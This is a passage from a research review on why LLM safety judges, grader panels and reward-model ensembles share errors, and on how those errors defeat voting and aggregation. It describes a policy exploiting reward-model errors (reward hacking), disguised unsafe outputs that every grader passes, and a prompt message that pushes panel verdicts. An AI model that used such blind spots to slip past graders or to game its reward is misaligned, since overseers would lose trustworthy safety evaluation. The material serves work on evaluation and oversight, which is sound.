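Suppose 10% of outputs are unsafe, and three graders each flag 80% of unsafe outputs and 10% of safe ones. A flag from one grader is then eight times as likely on an unsafe output as on a safe one. If the graders' errors are independent, three flags multiply the odds that an output is unsafe by 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, which raises the probability from 10% to 98%. If the graders make identical errors, the second and third flags add no information, and the probability is only 47%. When all three graders pass an output, the chance that it is unsafe is about 0.12% if their errors are independent and 2.4%, or 20 times as high, if their errors are identical.

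That calculation uses the graders' real error rates, but Dawid and Skene's method also has to estimate them. If the three graders always agree, the best-fitting estimates are a base rate of 17% and error rates of zero. The method therefore counts the 20 joint misses and 90 joint false flags as correct verdicts.

Adding a better grader doesn't necessarily help. Suppose A and B make identical errors, and a third grader, F, makes independent errors on only 5% of unsafe and 5% of safe outputs. A and B always agree, so the method treats their verdicts as correct.

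| | Real miss rate | Estimated miss rate | Real false-flag rate | Estimated false-flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| F | 5% | 53% | 5% | 7% |

F gets a high estimated miss rate because it correctly passes most of the 90 safe outputs that A and B flag. A developer who relied on these estimates would discard F, the best grader.

Gorbett and colleagues tested the method on pairs of language models that judged whether claims were true. Two models can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes, so the lower of their two estimated error rates should be a ceiling on their shared error rate. For claims about film reviews, the actual shared error rate exceeded this ceiling in 51 of 78 pairs. For simple factual statements, where the models made few errors, it exceeded the ceiling in only nine of 105 pairs. In Kohli's study, neither this method nor weighting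 judges by accuracy recovered more than 11% of the accuracy the panel had lost to correlation.

A weighted majority vote has the same weakness. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) notes that such a vote is the best possible rule when the weights are accurate and the judges are conditionally independent. Language-model judges are unlikely to be conditionally independent, it adds, because they share training text, designs, prompt templates and ways of failing on safety questions. The paper proves that majority voting can then do worse than a rule that accounts for the dependence. Applying such a rule requires knowing the form of the dependence, which may not be possible to work out from the verdicts.

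### Rasch models and the hierarchical repair

The many-facet Rasch model also multiplies probabilities over raters. If a disguise makes an output look four logits less harmful to every grader, the model estimates its harmfulness four logits too low. The raters' fit statistics stay normal because they are also calculated from the panel's own ratings.

Shared errors also make the model's standard errors too small. When an output's harmfulness equals the raters' thresholds, the standard error of its estimated harmfulness is 2/√*k* logits for *k* raters, ignoring uncertainty about the thresholds. Four raters give a standard error of 1 logit, and 100 raters give 0.2. A developer could also get 0.2 by running one consistent grader 100 times, though the repeated verdicts would add no information.

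Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, identified a related problem in exam marking. Each pupil answers several questions, and several raters mark each answer. The Rasch model treats every mark as separate evidence of the pupil's ability. Its estimate of that ability therefore appears to grow more precise without limit as raters are added, even though the pupil has answered no more questions.

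In safety testing, the model under test takes the place of the pupil. Suppose its outputs vary around its general level of harmfulness with a variance of 1, and rater noise also has a variance of 1. With ten outputs and ten raters, the correct standard error for the general level is 0.33, but treating all 100 ratings as independent gives 0.14. Even with unlimited raters, the correct figure is 0.32, because the estimate still relies on only ten outputs and the model may answer other requests differently.

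Patz and colleagues fixed this by adding an "ideal rating" for each answer, the mark a perfectly accurate rater would give. The pupil's ability affects the ideal rating, and each rater's mark varies around it according to that rater's bias and inconsistency. More raters can make the ideal rating more certain, but uncertainty about the pupil's ability can't fall below what it would be if every ideal rating were known.

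Researchers compared the Rasch model with a hierarchical model on simulated marks for 500 pupils, with five questions and three raters. The true variance in ability was 4. The Rasch model's 95% interval for that variance was 2.8 to 3.9, which excludes the true value, while the hierarchical model's was 3.1 to 5.4, which includes it. The researchers had generated the data from the hierarchical model, which gave it an advantage in this comparison.

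John Linacre, who developed the many-facet Rasch model, replied in *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective* that the right model depends on the raters' job. If they are independent experts with their own views, each rating adds information about the performance. If they are scoring machines that should all give the same correct rating, extra ratings serve only as quality control. Real raters are usually somewhere in between, because examiners ask them both to use their expertise and to conform. A grader that enforces a written safety policy is closer to a scoring machine, so the hierarchical model suits it better.

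But the hierarchical model still assumes that raters err independently around the ideal rating. Patz and colleagues describe the estimate of that rating as a kind of consensus among the raters who marked the answer. If all the graders pass a disguised output, the estimated ideal rating will be "safe". The model corrects the false precision that comes from treating several ratings of one output as if they were ratings of different outputs, but it can't detect an error that every rater makes.

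### Why the scores can't reveal a common error

Without further assumptions, no statistical method can find an error that all the graders share from the scores alone. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this for numerical scores in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Apart from constant differences between graders, each score is the output's true quality plus the grader's error. Adding any amount *h* to the true quality and subtracting *h* from every grader's error leaves all the scores the same.

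Suppose three graders score an output's safety at 7, 8 and 9. The true value might be 8, with errors of −1, 0 and +1, or it might be 3, with errors of +4, +5 and +6. The graders disagree by the same amount in both cases, and collecting more scores from graders who share the same error wouldn't help tell the cases apart.

Afrin and Shihab also derive how the correlation divides error between disagreement and the panel's average. If each of *k* graders has error variance σ² and there are no constant differences between them, then

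expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ)(*k* − 1) / *k*

variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*

Disagreement here is the average squared distance between the graders' scores and the panel's mean. Disagreement and the error variance of the mean add up to σ², the error variance of a single grader. If individual accuracy stays the same, any fall in disagreement therefore means an equal rise in the error variance of the mean. With three graders and σ² = 1, independent errors give a disagreement of 0.67 and an error variance of 0.33 for the mean. At an error correlation of 0.5, disagreement is 0.33 and the error variance of the mean is 0.67. With identical errors, disagreement is zero and the mean is no more accurate than a single grader.

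Finding an error that graders share requires an outside reference, such as human labels, which may itself contain errors. If the reference is wrong about an output, every grader that is right appears to make the same mistake. Suppose graders have independent errors with variance 1, and an evaluator compares them with a reference whose own independent errors have variance 0.5. The graders' errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.33 when the real correlation is zero. If the reference instead shares the graders' mistakes, the comparison will hide them.

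Afrin and Shihab show that two references can remove the false correlation if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the graders' errors. The evaluator measures each grader's error against one reference and compares it with errors measured against the other. The references should work in different ways, as an exact automated check and a separate judge do. Two closely related language models would probably make related errors. Many safety questions have no exact check, so a suitable second reference may be hard to find.

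### Counting contradictions

Logical contradictions can provide some of the missing evidence without labels. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one is true, and ask each model about the two claims separately. A model that agrees that 61 is less than 72 and also that 61 is greater than 72 must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. Counting these cases gives a minimum rate of shared error, which the researchers call the consistency floor.

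The count misses shared errors that are consistent. In one example, two models judge 100 pairs of claims, and both accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of those pairs, both models also accept the true claim, so the count gives a shared error rate of at least 6%. In the other four, both accept the false claim and reject the true one. Someone without the correct answers can't distinguish these four pairs from pairs where both models are right.

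Gorbett and colleagues prove that no method can give a higher guaranteed minimum from the verdicts alone. The only guaranteed maximum is the share of pairs in which both models accept the same claim, since all of those claims could be false. This maximum is too high to be useful. Across the four datasets, its median for the models' ordinary answers was between 71% and 94%, while the median rate of shared error was between 2% and 33%.

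The share of shared errors that the count detects depends on the kind of mistakes the models make. Across 15 open-weight models, it detected 71% to 98% of the shared errors in ordinary yes-or-no answers, depending on the dataset. Much of this success came from the models' tendency to answer "yes" to everything. When the researchers raised the threshold for a "yes" to remove that tendency, the count detected 30% to 78%. They also tested probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity instead of its answer. On one set of reading-comprehension questions, the count detected only 5% of the shared errors of one type of probe. In 73% of all these shared errors, both probes had consistently reversed the two claims.

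The researchers tested claims with known answers, not safety verdicts. To adapt the method, an evaluator could ask graders separately whether an output complies with a policy and whether it violates the policy. If two graders said yes to both, they would share an error, though the count wouldn't show whether it was a miss or a false flag. The guarantee would also require every output to either clearly comply with the policy or clearly violate it, because when an output is borderline, it may be that neither answer is wrong.

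Graders that have learned to treat a disguised output as safe would probably label it both compliant and not a violation, so they would all pass the consistency check. Training graders to answer more consistently could lower the count of failed checks without removing any shared errors, so a count near zero is not evidence that graders rarely make the same errors.

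## How often do language-model judges make the same mistakes?

Language models from different companies make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance. Most of the evidence comes from tests of reading comprehension and general knowledge. However, one study of safety verdicts found that a panel of six models wrongly flagged 21.6% of harmless items, compared with the 8.6% expected if their errors were independent.

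### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli used their most common answer as the reference label.

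Individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, which makes the effective number of raters about 2.2. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. If the judges had the same error rates but made their errors independently, the majority vote would have been right on about 94% of pairs.

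All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Kohli estimates that the error rate would be about 0.02% if the judges made mistakes independently. On another 22 pairs, every judge was wrong, but they did not all choose the same wrong answer. Someone who reviewed only the disagreements would find those 22 errors but miss the 29 unanimous ones.

Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs and on two other tasks. In one task, the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations, and in the other, RewardBench, it picks the better of two answers to a request.

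| Task | Mean error correlation | Effective number of raters | Majority vote | Best single judge | Majority vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing an explanation | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

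Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature barely changed the result. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the error correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Other ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on the first set of sentence pairs, lower than a simple majority vote. Kohli also tried weighting the votes based on the correlations between judges, which recovered about a fifth of the loss on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on the explanations task to 86.2%.

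Kohli did not test *CARE* (2026), a method that models hidden influences on all the judges, such as the length or formality of a response. Kohli says an earlier version reduced aggregation error by up to 25%, but expects such methods to reach the same limit, because judges from the same family are only slightly more correlated than judges from different families. That argument isn't conclusive, because length can influence judges from every family. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), automated ratings of how wordy a response was correlated at 0.87 with its actual length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. A method that removes the influence of length might correct this shared error, but it would need to assume that length shouldn't affect the rating so strongly.

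### Are these really errors?

Some of the judges' "errors" are reasonable minority opinions. Kohli chose equal numbers of pairs with low, medium and high human disagreement, so contested pairs were common. If 45 of 100 people answer "neutral", 40 "contradiction" and 15 "implied", a judge that answers "contradiction" counts as wrong. Several judges that favour the same defensible reading will then appear to share a mistake. Of the 51 pairs that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the most contested third and only five from the least contested. On average, 35% of people had given the panel's answer.

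Narrow human majorities can't explain most of the overlap in the judges' mistakes, though. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers, had the lowest effective number of judges of the four.

Another possible explanation is that some pairs are hard. In Kohli's analysis, difficulty explained about 7% of the panel's shortfall on the first set, or 13.5% with finer categories, and at most about a third on any of the sentence and explanation tasks. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and Cong and colleagues found that people and language models struggle with different news summaries. Kohli's measure may therefore miss some pairs that are hard for every model.

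Kohli also compared the judges with people and estimated that a panel of ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters. Those figures imply an average error correlation of 0.08 to 0.16, well below the 0.33 to 0.39 for language models on the same tasks. However, Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing labels at random from each item's pool, so the estimates can't show whether particular annotators tended to make the same mistakes. Random slips also lower the correlation between people's errors without making their ratings more accurate.

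In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) compared judges with people without treating minority answers as errors. They ran 32 judges on Kohli's sentence and explanation tasks and checked how closely the judges' votes matched the split of opinion among people. If 60 of 100 people answered "neutral", for example, about 60% of the judges should have done so. The 32 judges matched the human split about as closely as two to four randomly chosen people would. When they counted errors against the most common human answer, as Kohli did, the panel was worth 2.0 to 2.2 independent judges, so more than tripling the number of judges had added almost nothing.

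### Do different families make different mistakes?

Developers often build panels from different companies' models in the hope that their errors will differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same errors, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On the smaller one, which covers 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the larger leaderboard, which covers 349 models and usually has more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

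Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed because test writers include tempting wrong answers. The measure also doesn't work for yes-or-no safety verdicts, because two graders that are both wrong about an output must have given the same answer. For these verdicts, it is more useful to measure how often the graders are wrong about the same outputs.

Kim and colleagues also estimated which models share the most wrong answers. On the smaller leaderboard, accuracy mattered more than sharing a company. Their regression predicts the same wrong answer 60% of the time for two models of average accuracy from different companies, 62% if they share a company, and 74% if they come from different companies but are both one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company or a basic architecture each added about seven percentage points, slightly more than the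 five points from higher accuracy. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that accounts for the probability each model assigned to each answer.

Shared mistakes can also distort the scores a judge gives other models. Kim and colleagues treated one model's answers as the answer key and graded the other models against it. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and the other model on 60. They are both right on 55 and both wrong on 15, and on nine of those 15 they choose the same wrong answer. The judge then credits the model with 64 correct answers. If the model is closely related to the judge and chooses the same wrong answer on 14 of the 15, it gets credit for 69.

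In the leaderboard data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't reward a right answer to a question it gets wrong. Goel and colleagues also found that judges favour models that resemble them. In safety testing, a model might comply with a harmful request because it doesn't recognise the harm, and a related grader might pass the response for the same reason, making the model appear safer than it is. Kim and colleagues recommend using correct labels to measure the error for each combination of judge and model.

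Gorbett and colleagues directly tested whether choosing models from different families reduces shared errors. They used 15 models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. This comparison used two kinds of probe on the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. The table compares same-family pairs of models with different-family pairs.

| | Same family | Different families |
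|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, first kind of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Both accept the same false claim | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, second kind of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Both accept the same false claim | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing model families lowered the error correlation but had little effect on how often both probes accepted a false claim. About half of that joint error rate would have occurred even if the probes' errors had been independent, because each probe was often wrong. The modest fall in correlation reduced the other half by only about one percentage point. The joint error rate varied far more between pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%.

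Two families contained only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average. Since they could appear only in mixed pairs, they made mixing look worse than it was. Without them, the joint error rate for the second kind of probe was 8.4% both within and across families, while mixing still lowered the rate for the first kind by about one point. Disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors, so a person who reviewed every disagreement would still miss most of those errors.

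Kohli's nine judges also show that errors can be almost as correlated between companies as within one. The average error correlation was 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family left a panel of seven equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, below the average of 2.1 for panels of seven drawn from the nine. The best judges tended to make mistakes on the same hard items.

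A judge with a different design may still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied Jev, a classifier-like model that outputs a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of human-rated essays, dialogues and answers, then checked how three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek judged the same items. These models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, a second classifier of this type, the models repeated the wrong answer in 87% of verdicts, compared with an expected 48%.

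Some of those errors may also be matters of opinion. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on items that several people had rated, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' rubrics left out, so that every judge following the rubric would differ from the human label in the same way. Whatever its cause, the overlap is a problem for a developer who relies on a second judge to correct the first one's confident mistakes.

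### The case for panels

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, recommend replacing a single large judge with a panel of smaller models from different families. Across six datasets, the panel did better than the large judge at less than a seventh of the cost. It was also less biased towards answers from its members' own families.

A panel can beat a typical judge without beating the best one, so this doesn't contradict Kohli's findings. On Kohli's first set of sentence pairs, the nine judges' average accuracy was 67.5%, and their majority vote was 4.5 percentage points better. The panel beat GPT-4o, which was right 64.6% of the time, by more than seven points, but was almost no better than Qwen3-32B. A panel therefore offers some protection against choosing a bad judge, since developers without reference labels don't know which judge is best, and the best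 one varies by task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was the best judge on the second set of sentence pairs and on RewardBench.

Voting can correct the kind of bias that Verga and colleagues reduced. If judges from different model families each favour their own family's answers, their biases can partly cancel out. Voting cannot correct an error that all the judges make, such as mistaking the same disguised request for a harmless one.

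Adding a judge can lower a panel's accuracy when the new judge's errors overlap with those of the existing members. In Kohli's study, removing any one of six judges made the majority vote more accurate on the first set of sentence pairs. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised accuracy by 1.3 points, even though Gemini was slightly more accurate than the average judge.

Developers can make a panel more accurate by choosing judges that complement one another instead of the most accurate individual judges. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two members. In all eight tests, at least one swap raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made the panel more diverse. The new members ranked between 15th and 32nd of the 32 judges in individual accuracy, while those they replaced ranked in the top six. The researchers used the same items to select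 the panels and measure their accuracy, so the gains would probably be smaller on new items.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, by contrast, none of the juries that Rao and Callison-Burch tested was significantly more accurate than its best member. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models from 21 providers, explains that no method of voting or choosing among models can succeed on questions that every model gets wrong. The average correlation between pairs of models underestimates how often every model is wrong, and the gap grows as more models are added.

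Letting judges discuss a case may make them agree more without reducing the error they share. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up. Three rounds of debate between copies of the same model reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the error the copies shared on each question essentially unchanged. Teams of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies. No mixture beat the most accurate model on its own, and models from the same family were not clearly more correlated than others.

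People can average numerical estimates like these in a way they can't average yes-or-no verdicts. The debate result is still relevant to safety panels, because a developer who measured only agreement would see a large improvement even though accuracy had barely changed.

### What researchers have measured on safety verdicts

*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Six open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters reviewed items from six safety datasets. The items included harmful requests, responses from language models, toxic dialogue and descriptions of immoral acts. The panel flagged an item if at least four models did.

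Individually, the models wrongly flagged an average of 36.4% of harmless items. Majority voting reduced this to 21.6%, but would have reduced it to 8.6% if the models had erred independently at the same individual rates. Voting therefore achieved about half the improvement that independence would have allowed.

Hu and Qu also asked the models to judge each item again after telling them that six other reviewers had abstained. In this round, the average model missed 8.2% of harmful items and the panel missed 6.3%. If six models each missed 8.2% independently, the panel would miss only about 0.9%. Some of the gap reflects differences between the datasets, since the panel missed 16.4% of harmful items in one and none in another. The panel's false-flag rate was 43.0%, close to the 43.9% expected from independent errors. Models can therefore share many of their misses while their false flags overlap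 no more than expected by chance, so a developer needs to measure the two separately.

A shared prompt can also push every member towards the same error. When a message in the prompt said that six reviewers had labelled a harmless item "unsafe", the models' average false-flag rate rose to 87.5%, and the panel flagged every harmless item. A panel whose members made errors independently at that rate would also flag nearly all of them, so the individual error rates are enough to explain the panel's result. The models followed others towards "unsafe" much more readily than towards "safe": they changed about 75% of opposing verdicts to "unsafe" and 17% to "safe". Newer models from OpenAI varied widely in how easily the message swayed them. Hiding each grader's verdict from the others until all have voted would remove this source of shared error.

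Li and colleagues had 32 models judge the toxicity of 1,000 online comments, each with at least 50 human ratings, and found that the panel provided about as much information as 1.7 independent judges. That implies an average error correlation of about 0.58. If two safety graders each missed 20% of unsafe outputs and their errors had the same correlation, both would miss about 13% of unsafe outputs, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. But people rather than models wrote these comments, and the sample contained equal numbers from five levels of toxicity, so it probably had more borderline cases than ordinary traffic.

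Other studies of harmful content measure agreement without separating shared errors from shared correct verdicts. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), language models labelling harmful posts about US elections agreed with one another more than human annotators did. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlations between judges' verdicts on whether jailbreaks had succeeded, and even judges of the same type disagreed on many cases.

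None of these studies reports how often the strongest current models all pass the same harmful output. Evaluators could measure this with a modest collection of confirmed unsafe outputs, provided they found those outputs without relying on the graders' flags. If a panel's joint miss rate were 5%, a sample of 400 would contain about 20 joint misses, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly two percentage points.

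## Why do reward models trained on the same data fail together?

Reward models often start from the same language models and learn from the same preference data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Those mistakes matter more than a prompted judge's because developers train another model, called the policy, to get high scores from the reward model, and the policy drifts towards answers that the reward model overrates. A developer can combine several reward models into an ensemble, but the policy can still exploit an error they all make, and disagreement between their scores won't reveal it.

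### Where the shared errors come from

Developers usually build a reward model by fine-tuning an existing language model on preference pairs. Two reward models can therefore share pretraining text, a base model, preference pairs, and the language model that labelled those pairs.

Many open reward models, whose weights anyone can download, use the same base model, directly or indirectly, or have learned from very similar data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that this was true of 16 of the 20 highest-scoring models on RewardBench, the standard test of reward models.

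Many of the links between reward models involve one company, Skywork AI. It trained two reward models on the same 80,000 preference pairs, one based on Google's Gemma 2 27B and the other on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, according to *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025). A third model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, extends Skywork's Llama model, according to *AdaJudge* (2026). *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that Skywork's preference set and the one made for INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the company INF Tech, both draw on the collections HelpSteer2, Magpie, OffsetBias and WildGuard. If a developer combined these four reward models, three would have a Llama 3.1 base, and the preference data would overlap.

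Results are similar on a harder test, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues' *RewardBench 2* (2025). Its top 21 graders include 15 reward models. Skywork made seven of these, and 14 appear from their names to be built on Llama, Gemma or Qwen.

One language model may also have written the labels. GPT-4 scored all 255,864 answers in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, on four criteria (*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) describes the process). Qwen's reward model WorldPM-72B learned from 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found UltraFeedback in a larger mixture of 272,898 pairs and noted that GPT-4 had sometimes given the preferred and rejected answers the same score. If GPT-4 consistently overrated some kind of answer, every reward model trained on its labels could learn to overrate it too. In *Subliminal Signals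 in Preference Labels* (2026), preference labels from biased judges even gave neutral models behavioural traits unrelated to the answers' quality.

Liu and colleagues tried to improve on this with 26 million pairs drawn from more than 40 public sources. In the first stage, several language models labelled the pairs, guided by human-labelled examples, and the researchers pooled the labels to limit any one model's bias. In the second stage, they kept a pair without relabelling it if an existing reward model was confident enough in the original label. This makes such a large dataset practical, but mislabelled pairs remain when the reward model makes the same mistake as the original labeller.

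*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and prompted judges preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time and wordy ones 60.1% of the time. It traced such shared biases to patterns in the training data of widely used reward models.

### What a base model passes on

Reward models can also differ because of their base models, even with identical preference data. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used reward models to score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

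In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. When the question was positive, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships lower. The base models' word probabilities had the same pattern before any preference training.

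The researchers then trained new reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early on but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. Closing it seemed to take roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even then a reward model based on Qwen still differed from the other two. A published pair of reward models still differed after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

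Two reward models with the same base model would probably have similar biases, so their agreement would partly reflect the base model rather than the people who supplied the preferences. But the study used one-word answers, and preferring "Freedom" to "Love" isn't a safety error, so the study doesn't show how much these biases affect safety scores.

Later training may also matter more than a shared base model. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compared the preferences of language models, not reward models. It found almost no correlation (0.05) between the preferences of Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3.1, which have the same base weights but different later training. This is weak evidence, because Hermes gave a usable answer to only 37% of the questions and its preferences correlated poorly with those of every other model.

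*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested five well-known reward models on 1,183 pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer. Overall accuracy ranged from 84% to 92%. Four of the five models were least accurate on discrimination, one of five risk categories, with accuracy between 76% and 86%. A shared weak category doesn't prove that the models fail on the same answers. In a separate test of gender bias, the five models didn't all lean in the same direction.

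### The founding experiment

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of pretraining from that of fine-tuning in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five runs used the same collection of web text and differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text. The researchers then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, again changing only the seed, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

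The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without factual errors. The reward models for the first two tasks learned from human preferences, and those for the third learned from labelled examples of whether one text supports another.

The 25 reward models performed almost identically on ordinary test data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

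The researchers then used the reward models to choose outputs by best-of-*n* selection, in which the policy generates *n* answers to a request and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger *n* selects more strongly for high scores. The table shows how often two of the largest reward models picked the same Reddit summary.

| Summaries to choose from | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | Random choice |
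|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

Some of this decline is inevitable, because more options make an exact match less likely. The scores are clearer evidence of shared error. With 64 summaries, a reward model scored its own pick 2.21 points above a typical summary. Other reward models scored that pick 1.96 points above a typical summary if they had the same pretraining seed, and 1.68 points above if they had different seeds. Models with the same pretraining seed therefore shared more of the first model's overrating.

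Agreement also fell during reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the policy to raise its score. It fell furthest when the penalty for moving away from the original policy was weak.

Reward models can agree on ordinary data but disagree on other answers because more than one rule fits the training data. Suppose the safer answer in almost every training pair refuses a dangerous request and also opens with an apology. One reward model might learn to reward refusals and another to reward apologies, yet they would agree on nearly every ordinary answer. A policy trained against the second might learn to apologise and then give the dangerous information. The first reward model would give those answers low scores, and the disagreement would expose the problem. If both had learned to reward apologies, both would give those answers high scores, and comparing the scores would not reveal the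 problem.

### What ensembles fixed

Eisenstein and colleagues next combined reward models in groups of five. All the models in a fine-tuning ensemble shared a pretraining seed, while each model in a pretraining ensemble had a different one. To combine the scores, they tried the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation, the last of which lowers the combined score when the models disagree.

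Some of these methods need an adjustment because reward model scores have no fixed zero. If one member scored every answer to a request five points lower than the others, the minimum would nearly always be that member's score. For the preference tasks, the researchers therefore added a term to the training objective that pushed the two scores in each pair to sum to zero.

The table shows how often the chosen answer beat one from the original policy, using the largest reward models and the mean score.

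| Task | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

For Reddit summaries, the pretraining ensemble lost about a third fewer comparisons than a single reward model. How the scores were combined made little difference, and the plain mean was usually best or close to it. On the news task, ensembles helped only slightly.

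A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the errors. The researchers also used a prompted PaLM 2 model that had not been trained on those data. It favoured the ensembles too, but found more cases where further reinforcement learning made the answers worse. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar risk with prompted judges, which favour models trained on synthetic data from the judge itself or a related model.

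Later studies also found benefits from ensembles. Afrin and Shihab had scoring models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. An ensemble of five overrated its choices less than single models did, and picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better than the mean at finding correct answers. The result may not generalise, because the model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time.

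*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) reports that a single small reward model was right on 44.6% of pairs in a helpfulness test, which is worse than guessing, while a mean ensemble was right on 55.0%. Fu and Xue warn that ensembles remain vulnerable to shared biases and propose merging several specialised components into one reward model. During reinforcement learning, their method generally did better than ensembles whose members differed only in seed. However, the components began as identical copies and learned from the same preference pairs, and the larger reward model that measured success also learned from those pairs. The experiment therefore can't show whether merging removes errors that come from the preference data.

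### What every member got wrong

In a reinforcement learning experiment on Reddit summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues used their smallest reward models and cut the penalty for changing the policy to a tenth of its earlier value. The evaluator's average score fell from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single reward model. A pretraining ensemble reduced the drop but didn't prevent it, and the score fell from −0.37 to −0.82.

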